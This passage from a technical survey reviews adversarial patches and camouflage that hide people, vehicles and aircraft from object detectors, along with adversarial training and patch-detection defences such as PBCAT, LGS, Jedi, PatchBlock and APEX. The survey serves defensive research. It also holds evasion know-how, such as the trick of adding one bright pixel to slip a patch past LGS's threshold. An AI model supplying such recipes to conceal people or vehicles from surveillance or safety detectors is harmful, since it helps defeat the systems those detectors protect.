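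*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* found nearly the opposite. Swapping one whole palette for another left the patterns about as ineffective as unoptimised ones. One possible reason is that a swap can change which areas are lighter than their neighbours. For example, if a pattern's three colours have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their replacements have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4, the darkest areas become the lightest. *CAPGen* defines a pattern by the relative size of its pixel values, so by that definition this swap changes the pattern as well as the colour. Neither study tested swaps that keep the order of brightness. Until someone does, a pattern's success in one palette is not evidence that it will work in another.

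A palette constraint also does not limit how much of each colour a patch uses. In a snowfield that is 90% white (brightness 0.9) and 10% dark branches (brightness 0.2), the average brightness is 0.83. A patch that uses the same two colours in equal amounts averages 0.55, so from far enough away for the pattern to blur, it would look like a grey shape on the snow.

### Matching a style instead of a picture

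The loosest reference is a general appearance, such as "like the grass nearby". Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, repaint whole vehicles this way in photographs. They adapt Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to match the vehicle either to the strip of image around it or to something typical of the type of scene, such as water for a boat on a lake or trees for a car park. They use the second reference so that the vehicle needn't change colour each time it moves.

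The style loss compares a neural network's average features over the vehicle with its average features over the reference. The two regions can differ in shape and size because the loss doesn't match individual pixels. Another term keeps the lightness of each vehicle pixel close to the original, to preserve windows, edges and shadows. The budget therefore has two references, the covered pixels for lightness and the surroundings for style. Both terms are penalties, so neither sets a maximum change.

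On photographs from the COCO data set, the detector Faster R-CNN had an AP of 85.6% for the original vehicles. The attack lowered this to 15.0% with the first reference and 16.6% with the second. Restyling without an attack term lowered it to 67.2% and 65.1%, respectively. On aerial images, restyling alone with the second reference cut another detector's AP from 97.8% to 52.9%. A car that looks like trees is harder to detect even if it wasn't optimised against the detector, so this kind of attack needs a restyled control, just as an ordinary patch needs a grey one.

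### Patches placed in the background

The Contextual Background Attack (*CBA*; Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) hides aircraft from detectors that analyse aerial images. Its patch fills the ground around the aircraft and leaves the aircraft itself unaltered. Although the patch is in the background, it doesn't look like the background.

The loss lowers the detector's confidence and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It has no term for resemblance to tarmac or grass, so the search can produce a garish patch.

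Lian and colleagues tested printed patches with scale models of aircraft. They trained each patch on Faster R-CNN, whose AP was 0.996 without a patch. An earlier type of patch placed on the aircraft lowered it to 0.752, one placed beside the aircraft to 0.968, and the background patch to 0.264. The background patch had the advantage of surrounding the aircraft, so the comparison doesn't hold patch area constant.

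The perturbation in this attack is large over the whole image and visible to anyone looking at the photograph, but it would be zero under a budget that counted only changes to the aircraft. A threat model for detectors therefore has to specify whether the attacker may alter the object, its surroundings or both.

### What printing, light and viewpoint do to a colour match

A disguise distance describes the patch's image file, which differs from what a camera records. If light dims a printed value of 0.7 by 20%, the camera records 0.56. This change of about 36/255 is more than four times a disguise limit of 8/255.

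A patch can still match its background when the lighting changes, if the same light falls on both. If the light scales both by 0.8, a wall and a patch that each reflect 0.7 will both appear as 0.56. They no longer match when the patch is in shade and the wall in sun, or when the print is glossy and the wall is matt. Two surfaces can also match in daylight but differ under a street lamp, because their pigments reflect different wavelengths.

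Training can prepare the attack for such changes, but it doesn't make the colours match. *CAPGen* varied contrast by up to 20% either way and rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees. As its formulas are written, the contrast and brightness changes apply to the scores that choose between base colours, not to the finished colours, so they would alter the mix of colours in the pattern. That is a poor model of changing light. The researchers also made coats and photographed people wearing them in snow and among shrubs. Both the recoloured coat and an ordinary AdvPatch coat hid the wearer from YOLOv5, and the recoloured one blended in better in the published pictures.

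The Voronoi study gives some idea of how much printing error the attack can tolerate, though it tested no printed patterns. Changing one colour of a forest palette while keeping the others fixed raised AP by up to about 0.17, and some hue changes made the attack stronger. A faulty ink might shift a single colour like this, but the test doesn't cover changes of light, which shift all the colours together.

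The background behind a patch changes with the viewpoint, so camouflage that matches the snow at eye level may appear against a dark forest when the camera is lower. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method edits one view and doesn't model the vehicle's shape or material. Their physical test avoided most of this difficulty because they projected the camouflage onto small 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room and photographed it from close to the projector.

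All 15 of these physical tests counted as successes, but the detection thresholds were high. A detection in the COCO scenes had to reach a confidence of 0.806, and some camouflaged vehicles scored up to about 0.71, which many systems would accept as a detection.

### How the studies judge concealment

| Study | Reference | What enforces the resemblance | Evidence from viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Starting image or tie-dye pattern | L-infinity limit or L2 penalty | None |
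| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | Picture of a camellia | L2 penalty | None |
| *Seeing Isn't Believing* | Seed picture | L2 and feature penalties | Pass or fail by ten raters |
| *CAPGen* | Colours of the scene | Three-colour palette | Naturalness, from 1 to 7 |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | Camouflage palettes | Palette and cell shapes | None |
| Fang and colleagues | Surroundings or typical scenery | Style, lightness and colour penalties | Choice between edited versions |
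| Lian and colleagues | None | Nothing | None |

The three studies with human raters asked them different questions. *Seeing Isn't Believing* calls a patch realistic if at least eight of ten people judge that it blends naturally into the scene, but doesn't report how many patches passed. *CAPGen*'s recoloured patch scored 4.64 for naturalness, compared with 1.73 for AdvPatch and 5.86 for ordinary textures. The paper gives the rated patch the same label as the patch in random colours, so it isn't clear whether these raters saw colours taken from a scene.

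Fang and colleagues asked people which of three edited vehicles best matched a reference. When the reference was the vehicle's surroundings, viewers chose Fang's method 53.1% of the time and Diff-PGD, an earlier attack, 36.5% of the time. When it was typical scenery, they chose Fang's method 85.3% of the time. These results don't show that the vehicles were hard to see, because a conspicuous vehicle could still match better than the other two.

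None of the three asked viewers to find anything, whereas the IAP study had people pick out the altered image. A more direct test of camouflage would show viewers whole scenes, ask them to find the person or vehicle, and record how often they succeed and how long they take. It should include the same object in ordinary camouflage, such as the unoptimised Voronoi patterns, since an adversarial pattern could score well just because its colours suit the scene.

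## Training a model against patches under a chosen budget

Adversarial training uses attacked images, and the perturbation budget determines what those images look like. A model trained on faint changes to every pixel resists a different set of attacks than one trained on strong changes to a few pixels, and it is hard to predict how much the two sets overlap.

### One objective, two constraints

To train a model against whole-image changes, the trainer looks for parameters θ that achieve

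min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the model, L is the loss, y is the correct label and E is the average over training images. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training.

For a masked patch, only the constraint on δ changes:

δ = 0 wherever m = 0, and ‖m·δ‖∞ ≤ β

Here β bounds the change inside the patch, and β = 1 allows any valid pixel values. The inner maximization can also search over the mask m to choose the patch's position.

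If β is larger than ε, neither set of perturbations contains the other, because the first excludes patches whose norm exceeds ε and the second excludes any change outside the mask. An attack such as PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the model also never trains on permitted perturbations that the attack fails to find.

### Early training with patches

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whole-image training against two attacks that alter part of an object: adversarial eyeglass frames on faces and stickers on stop signs. Under strong attacks, even the best models stayed below 40% accuracy on the faces and below 50% on the signs.

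They blamed the mismatch between budgets, because whole-image training worked better against the whole-image changes it was designed for. One face recogniser trained with bounds that rose to 16/255 kept 74% accuracy against whole-image changes of 8/255, but only 36% at 16/255.

Wu and colleagues then trained models against adversarial rectangles. Their attack slides a grey rectangle over the image to find where it raises the loss most, then runs masked PGD within that rectangle, with a bound of half the brightness range. Training with rectangles covering 10% of the image made the face recogniser much more robust to the eyeglass frames, even though the frames aren't rectangular and so fall outside the training budget. Training with smaller rectangles raised accuracy on 40 stickered stop signs above 90%.

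Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, optimised the patch's position and content together. Their patches covered 8 × 8 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, could take any pixel values and had to avoid the central 10 × 10 pixels. After each gradient step, the attack tried moving the patch two pixels in each of four directions and kept the move that raised the loss most. Half of each training batch consisted of unaltered images. The table gives the share of test images that each model got wrong under this attack:

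| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Random content, random place | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| Optimised content, fixed place | 85.1% | 93.9% |
| Optimised content, random place | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Optimised content and place | 45.1% | 10.6% |

On CIFAR-10, extra steps on the patch's content were a better use of computation than optimising its position, which looks valuable but takes five times as many forward passes through the model. When Rao and colleagues gave every method 50 passes, the model trained with random positions had an error of 35.7%, against 56.5% for the one trained with optimised positions. Its error was also lower than the 45.1% in the table, which took 125 passes. On traffic signs, a position search that used less computation by trying one random direction per step had an error of 10.4%, against 20.0% for random placement.

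The measured error also depends on the strength of the attack used in testing. The best CIFAR-10 model had an error of 24.4% when the attack used 50 steps and three starting points, and 45.1% under the full attack of up to 1,000 steps and 33 starting points.

With patch training, the error on unaltered images fell from 9.7% to 8.8% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 2.7% on traffic signs, whereas training against whole-image perturbations usually raises it. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so different from unaltered ones that learning to handle them doesn't interfere with classifying the unaltered ones.

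### How PBCAT makes its training images

In *PBCAT* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues extended patch training to object detectors. An image can contain many objects, and searching for the best patch position on each is slow. PBCAT needs one pass per optimisation step, whereas by their count Rao and colleagues' method would need 625 for an image with five objects, 25 attack steps and four candidate positions.

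It makes each training image as follows:

1. Each bounding box has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, whose side is √2/5 (about 0.28) times the box's diagonal. The patch's position is random but tends to be near the centre. With a fixed position, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch.
2. An 8 × 8 grid divides the patch into 64 sub-patches.
3. The trainer averages the size of the loss gradient in each sub-patch and keeps the half with the highest averages. These are the places where a change should affect the detector most.
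4. The attack changes pixel values in the chosen sub-patches by up to 64/255.
5. It also adds a change of up to 4/255 to every pixel value in the image.

The chosen sub-patches cover half of the square, the same area as a whole patch with a side of 0.2 times the diagonal. If the box is square, they take up 8% of it. If that box fills 5% of the image, the sub-patches at full strength have about the same L2 norm as the whole-image change, but only a sixteenth of its L1 norm.

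To save time, PBCAT uses each backward pass to update both the detector and the perturbation. This method, called free adversarial training, repeats each batch of images several times (eight in PBCAT) so that the perturbation can build up over several updates.

### Average precision under adaptive attack

Li and colleagues tested the detectors with three attacks that hide people. AdvPatch is a square patch on the person. AdvTexture is a repeating pattern that covers the clothes and works from many angles, and AdvCaT is a clothing pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage. They ran AdvPatch on the Inria set of photographs, and the two clothing attacks on a computer-generated person placed in 130 real scenes. All three attacks can change pixels by more than 64/255, PBCAT's training budget.

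The main detector was Faster R-CNN. The table gives average precision in percent, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50%. All the attacks were adaptive.

| Defence | Inria, no attack | AdvPatch | Generated person, no attack | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC (finds and removes patches) | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
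| Jedi (finds patches by local entropy) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| MTD (whole-image training) | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD (whole-image training) | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT has the highest precision under every attack and loses only 0.8 points on unaltered Inria photographs. In four videos of people wearing real adversarial clothing, it detected the wearer in most frames.

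The paper says that whole-image training did better than every defence that doesn't use adversarial training. For AdvOD, this holds against the clothing attacks but not against AdvPatch, where SAC and Jedi both outperform it. Both also outperform MTD against AdvPatch, and Jedi outperforms MTD against AdvTexture.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023) introduced AdvOD in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. They found that the backbone, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image, had to be adversarially trained as a classifier first. PBCAT also starts from such a backbone, but the MTD model in the table does not, which may explain part of MTD's much lower score against AdvTexture.

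This requirement adds to the training time. On eight graphics cards, PBCAT took 44 hours to train Faster R-CNN, compared with 34 for AdvOD. Both started from a backbone that other researchers had already trained, so these figures leave out the time spent training it. *PBCAT* leaves out the popular YOLO detectors because no such backbones were available for them.

### Which parts of the training matter

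Li and colleagues also trained versions of the detector without some of PBCAT's components:

| Training perturbation | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and whole-image change | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of the sub-patches and whole-image change | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Sub-patches chosen by gradient and whole-image change | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

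The last row is the full method, but its AdvTexture figure is 63.3 here and 60.2 in the main comparison. The difference is unexplained, though small compared with the gaps between rows.

Training on square patches alone left the detector no better against AdvPatch than having no defence, which scored 37.3. Whole-image changes therefore provide much of the protection, even against a patch. Adding square patches to them (the second row) beats AdvOD against AdvPatch but does worse than AdvOD against both clothing attacks. Only the version with gradient-chosen sub-patches beats AdvOD against all three attacks.

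The size of the sub-patches also affects precision. When the trainer selected individual pixels instead of sub-patches, precision fell to 67.4 against AdvPatch and 20.4 against AdvTexture, but rose slightly to 59.4 against AdvCaT. Keeping 30% or 70% of the sub-patches instead of half lowered precision against AdvPatch to 51.3 and 63.0, respectively. A defender who expects a different attack would probably have to tune these settings again.

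### Why larger training patches made results worse

Clothing covers much more of a person than a patch does, so training on larger patches seems an obvious way to prepare for it. Li and colleagues tried three sizes, each divided into 16 sub-patches:

| Side of training patch ÷ box diagonal | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 0.42 | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
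| 0.57 | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

In a square box, the largest patch covers 64% of the area before the trainer discards half of it. Li and colleagues suggest that a large, strong perturbation destroys too much information about the object, or that the detector lacks the capacity to learn from such images. The inner maximum of the objective becomes so large that no choice of parameters gives a low loss, and training makes little progress.

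At a bound of 64/255, limited capacity or difficulty in optimising the model seems a more likely explanation than destroyed information, because most outlines remain visible. Destroyed information is a good explanation for patches with unlimited pixel values. Wu and colleagues had a similar problem with whole-image training, which failed to make progress on faces at 16/255 unless they raised the bound in stages.

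PBCAT avoids the problem by splitting the budget between strong changes to a small area and changes to the whole image that are faint enough to leave the object recognisable.

### Does robustness transfer between budgets?

AdvOD's training never included a change as strong as a patch, yet it raised Faster R-CNN's precision under AdvPatch from 37.3 to 56.1. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model shows how this can happen. Whole-image noise shifts the model's score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, while a patch that changes its pixel values by *a* shifts the score by up to *a* times the sum of the absolute weights under the patch. Training against whole-image noise reduces the total sum, and if all the weights shrink evenly, every patch weakens in proportion. But the total can also fall when the background weights shrink and those on a person's chest don't, which leaves a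 patch on the chest as strong as before.

Results on real detectors, which aren't linear, are just as uneven. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on FCOS, which predicts boxes in a single stage, and on DN-DETR, which uses a transformer. For both, they halved the bound inside the patch to 32/255 and used smaller patches.

| Detector and attack | No defence | AdvOD | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
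| FCOS, AdvPatch | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| FCOS, AdvTexture | 0.0 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| FCOS, AdvCaT | 0.1 | 17.7 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, AdvPatch | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |
| DN-DETR, AdvTexture | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| DN-DETR, AdvCaT | 2.8 | 0.1 | 56.8 |

Whole-image training made FCOS far worse against AdvPatch and left DN-DETR with almost no protection against either clothing attack. PBCAT's gains also varied. It improved FCOS by only 4.1 points against AdvPatch, and DN-DETR trained with it still missed most people wearing AdvTexture. An improvement on one detector is therefore weak evidence that the same training budget will work on another.

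Other studies also found that transfer is limited. When Zhong and Liu trained on patches instead of scattered pixels, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 72.3% against two 3 × 3 patches on CIFAR-10, and from 10.0% to 35.8% against two 10 × 10 patches on ImageNet images. Adversarial training helped little against CamoPatch when the budget limited only area, and models trained under texture caps performed badly when the attacker ignored the caps.

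*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 models trained at one ε degrade substantially against attacks that differ only in ε. Outside computer vision, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares norm-bounded changes, made with PGD, with changes to a program's structure. Training against the structural changes gave no protection from PGD, which succeeded every time, and training against PGD did not reliably protect against the structural changes.

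### Training on patches made in advance

A trainer can make a set of patches before training and paste them into the training images, instead of attacking the model at every step. This replaces the inner maximum with a few fixed examples, and the model may learn those without learning to resist patches in general.

Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, built such a collection of patches faster with a method called incremental patch generation. It optimises a patch for 200 rounds on a random sample of about 550 photographs, saves it, then continues from that patch with a new sample. This produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, whereas the usual method took 49.40 hours to make one. The incremental patches were somewhat weaker, hiding 60.0% of objects on average, compared with 66.9% for the usual method.

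Lee and colleagues then trained a YOLOv5 detector on a mixture of clean images and images with 50 of these patches. The success rate of the patches used in training fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. However, new patches made against the retrained detector had a success rate of 58.8%, only 3.3 points below the original rate, though they describe this as a significant improvement in the model's inherent robustness.

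The detector's accuracy with the familiar patches is suspicious too. Its mean average precision, averaged over several overlap thresholds, was 0.755 on images with those patches and 0.468 on clean images. Covering part of an image shouldn't make objects easier to find. The detector may have learned to treat a patch as a sign of an object, which is the shortcut that PBCAT's random placement is meant to prevent. Training barely changed precision at 50% overlap on clean images, which went from 0.658 to 0.655.

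Bayer and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and retraining up to five times on YOLOv10. They put a patch on only a quarter of the people in the training images, because a detector trained on patches too often may learn to treat them as part of a person. Retraining on just the latest patches could weaken the detector against those from the previous round. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set fixed this, but new patches still lowered precision more than plain grey ones did. Average precision on clean images fell only from 0.59 to 0.58. The main drawback was time, as each patch took about 3.5 hours.

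### Training without optimised patches

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) had only 780 aerial photographs for training a car detector. Fine-tuning on adversarial patches was unstable with so little data, so they used patches of random noise and blacked out everything outside the cars' bounding boxes in some training phases. Under an adaptive attack with a patch on the car roof, the detector's average confidence in the cars was 0.62, compared with 0.14 after ordinary fine-tuning.

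The random patches contributed little of this gain, raising confidence from 0.14 to 0.25, which fits Rao and colleagues' finding that patches with random content are poor training material. Removing the background raised confidence to 0.59. The benefit was smaller in average precision, which under the same attack was 0.95 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.97 with ARMOR, because the attacked cars still scored higher than nearly everything else in the image. The gain in confidence therefore matters mainly to a system that discards detections below a fixed confidence, usually 0.5, and the strongest adaptive attack that Wang and colleagues tried lowered ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48. Without an attack, ARMOR lowered confidence from 0.96 to 0.92 in normal conditions and from 0.95 to 0.65 with motion blur.

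A model used with a certified defence needs to tolerate the defence's masks, so it can be trained with blank masks instead of patches. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* applied this to PatchCleanser. For a patch covering 2.4% of the image, certified accuracy rose from 1.7% to 53.5% with one classifier and from 4.8% to 60.0% with another, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

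## Detecting patches from local image statistics

A defender who doesn't want to retrain the model can look for the patch in each incoming image and remove or weaken it. Most of these defences search for an area with unusual statistics, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They don't need to know the patch's size in advance, but they can't guarantee a correct prediction. They also rely on the patch looking abnormal, which no perturbation budget requires.

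### Gradients in small windows

*Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) bases its defence, LGS, on the observation that patches pack many sharp changes into a small area. The gradient here is the change in pixel value from one pixel to the next, not the gradient of the model's loss. Its size at each pixel is √(h² + v²), where h and v are the horizontal and vertical changes. LGS rescales these sizes to g, which is 0 for the smallest in the image and 1 for the largest.

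It then averages g over overlapping windows of 15 × 15 pixels. If a window's average is above 0.1, each pixel value x in it becomes

x · (1 − λ·g)

where λ is usually 2.3 and the product λ·g can't exceed 1. LGS leaves the other windows alone. Suppose the gradients in a photograph range from 0 to 0.8:

| Area | Average gradient | Average g | Above 0.1? | Effect on a pixel with the average g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
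| Smooth sky | 0.01 | 0.01 | No | None |
| Faint patch on the sky | 0.06 | 0.08 | No | None |
| Grass | 0.16 | 0.20 | Yes | Falls to 54% of its value |
| Garish patch | 0.40 | 0.50 | Yes | Turns black |

LGS blacks out the garish patch, misses the faint one and darkens the harmless grass.

The rescaling makes the threshold of 0.1 relative to the sharpest edge in the image. If that edge had a gradient of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the faint patch would have an average g of 0.12 and LGS would darken it. An attacker can exploit this by adding one white pixel to a black area, which can raise the largest gradient to √2 (about 1.41). A window can then have an average gradient of up to 0.14 before rescaling without crossing the threshold.

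LGS worked well against attackers who didn't know about it. Karmon and colleagues' attack cut the Inception v3 classifier's accuracy to 11.0% with patches covering 2% of the image, and LGS restored it to 70.9%. On clean images, LGS lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 71.1%.

Naseer and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that ran each image through LGS but computed the loss gradient as if LGS had left the image unchanged. It succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 88% without a defence. This approximation was unnecessary because an attacker can differentiate through LGS itself. Yu, Chen and colleagues did so in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (2021), reducing the same classifier's accuracy to below 2%. Their patches were larger, at about 5% of the image, but LGS had kept accuracy at 69.4% against 4% patches when the attacker ignored the defence,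 so the better gradient probably explains most of the difference.

### Entropy

Jedi, which Tarchoun and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for areas with high entropy, a measure of how evenly pixel values spread over the available range. To compute it, sort the pixels in a window into bins by brightness and let pₖ be the share in bin k. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

If pixel values are sorted into 16 bins, an image window showing a flat wall has an entropy of 0 bits, one with its pixels split evenly between two bins has 1 bit, and one with its pixels spread evenly over all 16 has 4 bits. Jedi marks areas with abnormally high entropy, uses a neural network called an autoencoder to complete the outline of the patch, and fills in the area from its surroundings.

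Entropy and gradients can give conflicting results because entropy doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. A black and white checkerboard has very sharp gradients but only 1 bit of entropy, while a smooth ramp from black to white can have 4 bits and almost no gradient.

Faint changes barely affect entropy in busy areas, such as foliage, where pixels already fill most of the 16 bins. Each bin is 16 brightness steps wide, so a change of up to 8/255 moves a pixel by at most one bin.

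### Outlying segments

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) slides a 50-pixel window across the image to divide it into overlapping chunks. It computes the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours, which measures how much the pixel values in one chunk reveal about those in another. It then looks for outliers with an isolation forest, which repeatedly divides the data with simple splits and gives a high outlier score to any chunk that a few splits can separate from the rest.

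PatchBlock treats the top 1% of chunks as suspicious. It uses singular value decomposition to break each one into a sum of simple patterns, then keeps only the strongest, which hold 85–90% of the information. This removes fine detail but leaves the chunk recognisable.

PatchBlock raised a ResNet-50's accuracy against Brown and colleagues' patch from 3.0% to 68.7%, compared with 79.5% on clean images. It took 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop processor. For person detection, average precision rose from 14.28% to 92.86% on one data set and from 17.07% to 100% on another. These figures are close to 2/14, 13/14 and 7/41, so the detection tests may have included very few people. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they report no attack designed to get past it.

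### Feature norms inside the network

Feature norm clipping targets the patch's effect on the model instead of its appearance. A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one area. Many classifiers average these vectors before choosing a label. A small patch strongly affects only a few of them, so those few need large norms to change the average much.

Suppose 45 of the grid's 49 vectors have length 1 and point towards "dog", while the four under the patch point towards "toaster". The model classifies the image as "toaster" only if those four vectors are longer than 45/4, or 11.25. Real patches can succeed with shorter vectors, because the vectors from an ordinary scene point in many directions. In ResNet-50's last layer, Yu and colleagues found that the largest change a patch made to a vector averaged 3.4 times the mean length in the clean image.

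Their defence caps each vector's length at α times the mean length for that image, and shortens longer vectors without changing their direction. In the example, if the patch's vectors have length 12, the mean is 1.9. With α = 1.1, the cap is about 2.1, and the combined length of the patch's vectors falls from 48 to 8.4. The patch raises the cap, since the mean would be 1 without it, but not by enough for the attack to succeed.

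Against adaptive universal patches, clipping raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.3% to about 60% and lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 73.3%. With α = 1.0, accuracy under attack was 58.3%. It fell to 50.6% when the attacker made a separate patch for each image, and to 55.4% when a universal patch was four times as wide as it was high. A long patch can spread its influence over more vectors, so no single vector has to grow as much. A large, faint patch might benefit too. In the study of adversarial clothes, clipping stopped helping a detector once the patch was larger.

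### Fixed and relative thresholds

Suppose a patch with an entropy of 3 bits appears in two photographs. Local windows average 0.5 bits in the first, which shows a beach, and 3.2 bits in the second, which shows a forest. The standard deviation is 0.3 bits in both. A fixed threshold of 2 bits detects the patch in both photographs but also flags nearly the whole forest. A threshold two standard deviations above each image's mean is 1.1 bits for the beach and 3.8 bits for the forest. It detects the patch on the beach but misses it in the forest, where it flags few windows without the patch.

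Neither rule can separate the patch from the forest, because their entropies overlap. A relative threshold only changes the type of error. A rule that flags a fixed share of the image, like PatchBlock's, also flags part of every clean photograph, so the defence must alter flagged regions mildly enough not to spoil the image. An attacker can also influence a threshold computed from the attacked image, as with texture caps.

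*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a relative threshold to prepare images for a trained patch detector. It first filters out fine detail, then selects the areas where the filtered image is more than two standard deviations above its mean. Slightly blurring these areas is meant to make a patch elsewhere stand out. Training raised the detector's average precision at finding patches from 76.8% to 91.9%, and this step raised it only to 92.2%.

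In the same tests, LGS scored 5.7%, even with its threshold raised to 0.17, because it marked so many ordinary areas as patches. SAC, a defence that finds patches with a trained segmentation network and blacks them out, scored 0% on all three kinds of naturalistic patch, which resemble things such as dogs and flowers. The comparison favours NAPGuard, since Wu and colleagues trained it on their own collection of patches but did not retrain SAC.

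### Signal dilution

A small patch can have very unusual statistics and still have little effect on a measure taken over the whole image. Suppose the average gradient is 0.05 in the background and 0.40 in the patch:

| Patch and area measured | Patch's share of the area | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0% | 0.050 |
| 40 × 40 patch in a 224 × 224 image | 3.2% | 0.061 |
| 16 × 16 patch in a 224 × 224 image | 0.5% | 0.052 |
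| 16 × 16 patch in a 64 × 64 crop | 6.3% | 0.072 |

This effect, called signal dilution, can also weaken defences that score each area separately if they then compare the scores across the image. For example, a rule that flags the top 15% of pixels misses a small patch if a fifth of the image is foliage that scores higher than the patch. A defender who knows where to crop can solve this by removing the foliage.

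Wang, Ni and colleagues designed their defence, APEX, around this idea in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (2026). APEX works in three stages and requires no training on patches.

APEX runs the object detector with its confidence threshold lowered to 0.1, because a patch that hides a person usually pushes the detector's confidence below the normal threshold of about 0.5 but often leaves a weak detection. APEX then merges overlapping boxes and crops the image to those that remain. In preliminary tests at the lower threshold, the detector found 97% of the people in one data set but only 81% in another. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' growing patch counts as successful only if it pushes the target's confidence to 0.10 or below, which could leave APEX with no box to examine.

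APEX locates a patch by making two maps of each crop. To make the first, it blurs the crop, which weakens natural texture more than a patch's broad blocks of colour, then computes the mutual information between neighbouring areas, giving extra weight to areas with high entropy. The second map marks abrupt changes in the strength or direction of edges at three scales. APEX averages the two maps and marks the top 15% of pixels. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general tool for outlining objects, then divides the crop into segments, and APEX treats a segment as a patch if marked pixels cover more than 70% of it.

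**Filling it in.** APEX enlarges the resulting mask slightly, and an inpainting model called LaMa replaces the area with plausible background.

The paper's explanation of the first map conflicts with its formula. According to the explanation, mutual information drops sharply in a patch, but the formula gives high scores to areas with high mutual information, and APEX marks the highest scores. *PatchBlock* instead reports abnormally high mutual information in patches.

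The high values may come from how both defences estimate mutual information. If two unrelated blocks of 81 pixels each contain no repeated values, every pair of values occurs once, so the estimate is log₂ 81, or 6.3 bits, the highest possible for blocks of that size. If either block is flat, the estimate is 0. With so few pixels, the estimate largely measures how varied the pixel values are, so it may add little to what entropy already measures.

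The 15% rule also makes large patches hard to catch. If SAM outlines a patch as one segment covering more than 21% of the crop, the marked pixels can't cover 70% of that segment, because 0.15/0.7 ≈ 0.21. *CAPGen*'s patches, for example, covered 25% of each person's box. APEX could still catch such a patch if SAM divided it into several segments.

### APEX on difficult patches

Wang and colleagues tested APEX with eight attacks and five detectors. The table shows how often four defences located the patch, counting a match when the predicted and true areas overlapped by more than half:

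| Attack | SAC | Jedi | PAD | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (garish) | 37.8% | 48.2% | 68.9% | 82.4% |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 9.6% | 8.5% | 48.2% | 71.3% |
| LAP (naturalistic, irregular shape) | 1.4% | 5.7% | 40.0% | 62.3% |
| QR Code (infrared) | 15.8% | 19.3% | 45.4% | 66.4% |

PAD also combines two maps with SAM. With the YOLOv3 detector, APEX raised mean average precision under the LAP attack from 15.7% to 76.8%, compared with 60.2% for PAD. PAD or SAC did slightly better than APEX in a few pairings of attack and detector. APEX is slow, taking 7 to 9 seconds per image on one graphics card.

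Cropping helped APEX locate patches, but the blur map helped more. Without cropping, the share of patches located fell from 82.4% to 75.7% for garish patches and from 67.8% to 62.7% for naturalistic ones. Removing the blur map instead lowered these figures to 61.9% and 53.6%. Without the edge map, APEX located more patches but raised far more false alarms.

Three further tests used especially difficult cases. One used tiny patches, smaller than 32 × 32 pixels. Another used irregular patches, which were three floral designs from LAP. The third used background-coherent patches, where both the patch and the background had to have high entropy and many edges. The results appear only as a chart, in which APEX locates more patches than SAC, Jedi and PAD in all three tests, and SAC fails completely.

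The third test is weaker than its name suggests, because it measures whether APEX can find a patch amid clutter rather than whether it can find a camouflaged one. The rule requires both areas to be busy but doesn't require their colours or textures to match, so a garish patch in a crowded market could qualify.

Clutter in an image can cause false detections. In a test on abstract paintings, APEX cut attack success from 71.5% to 17.7% and located 78.4% of the patches, but its false positive rate was 27.5%. It often flagged painted faces as patches.

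### Adaptive attacks on APEX

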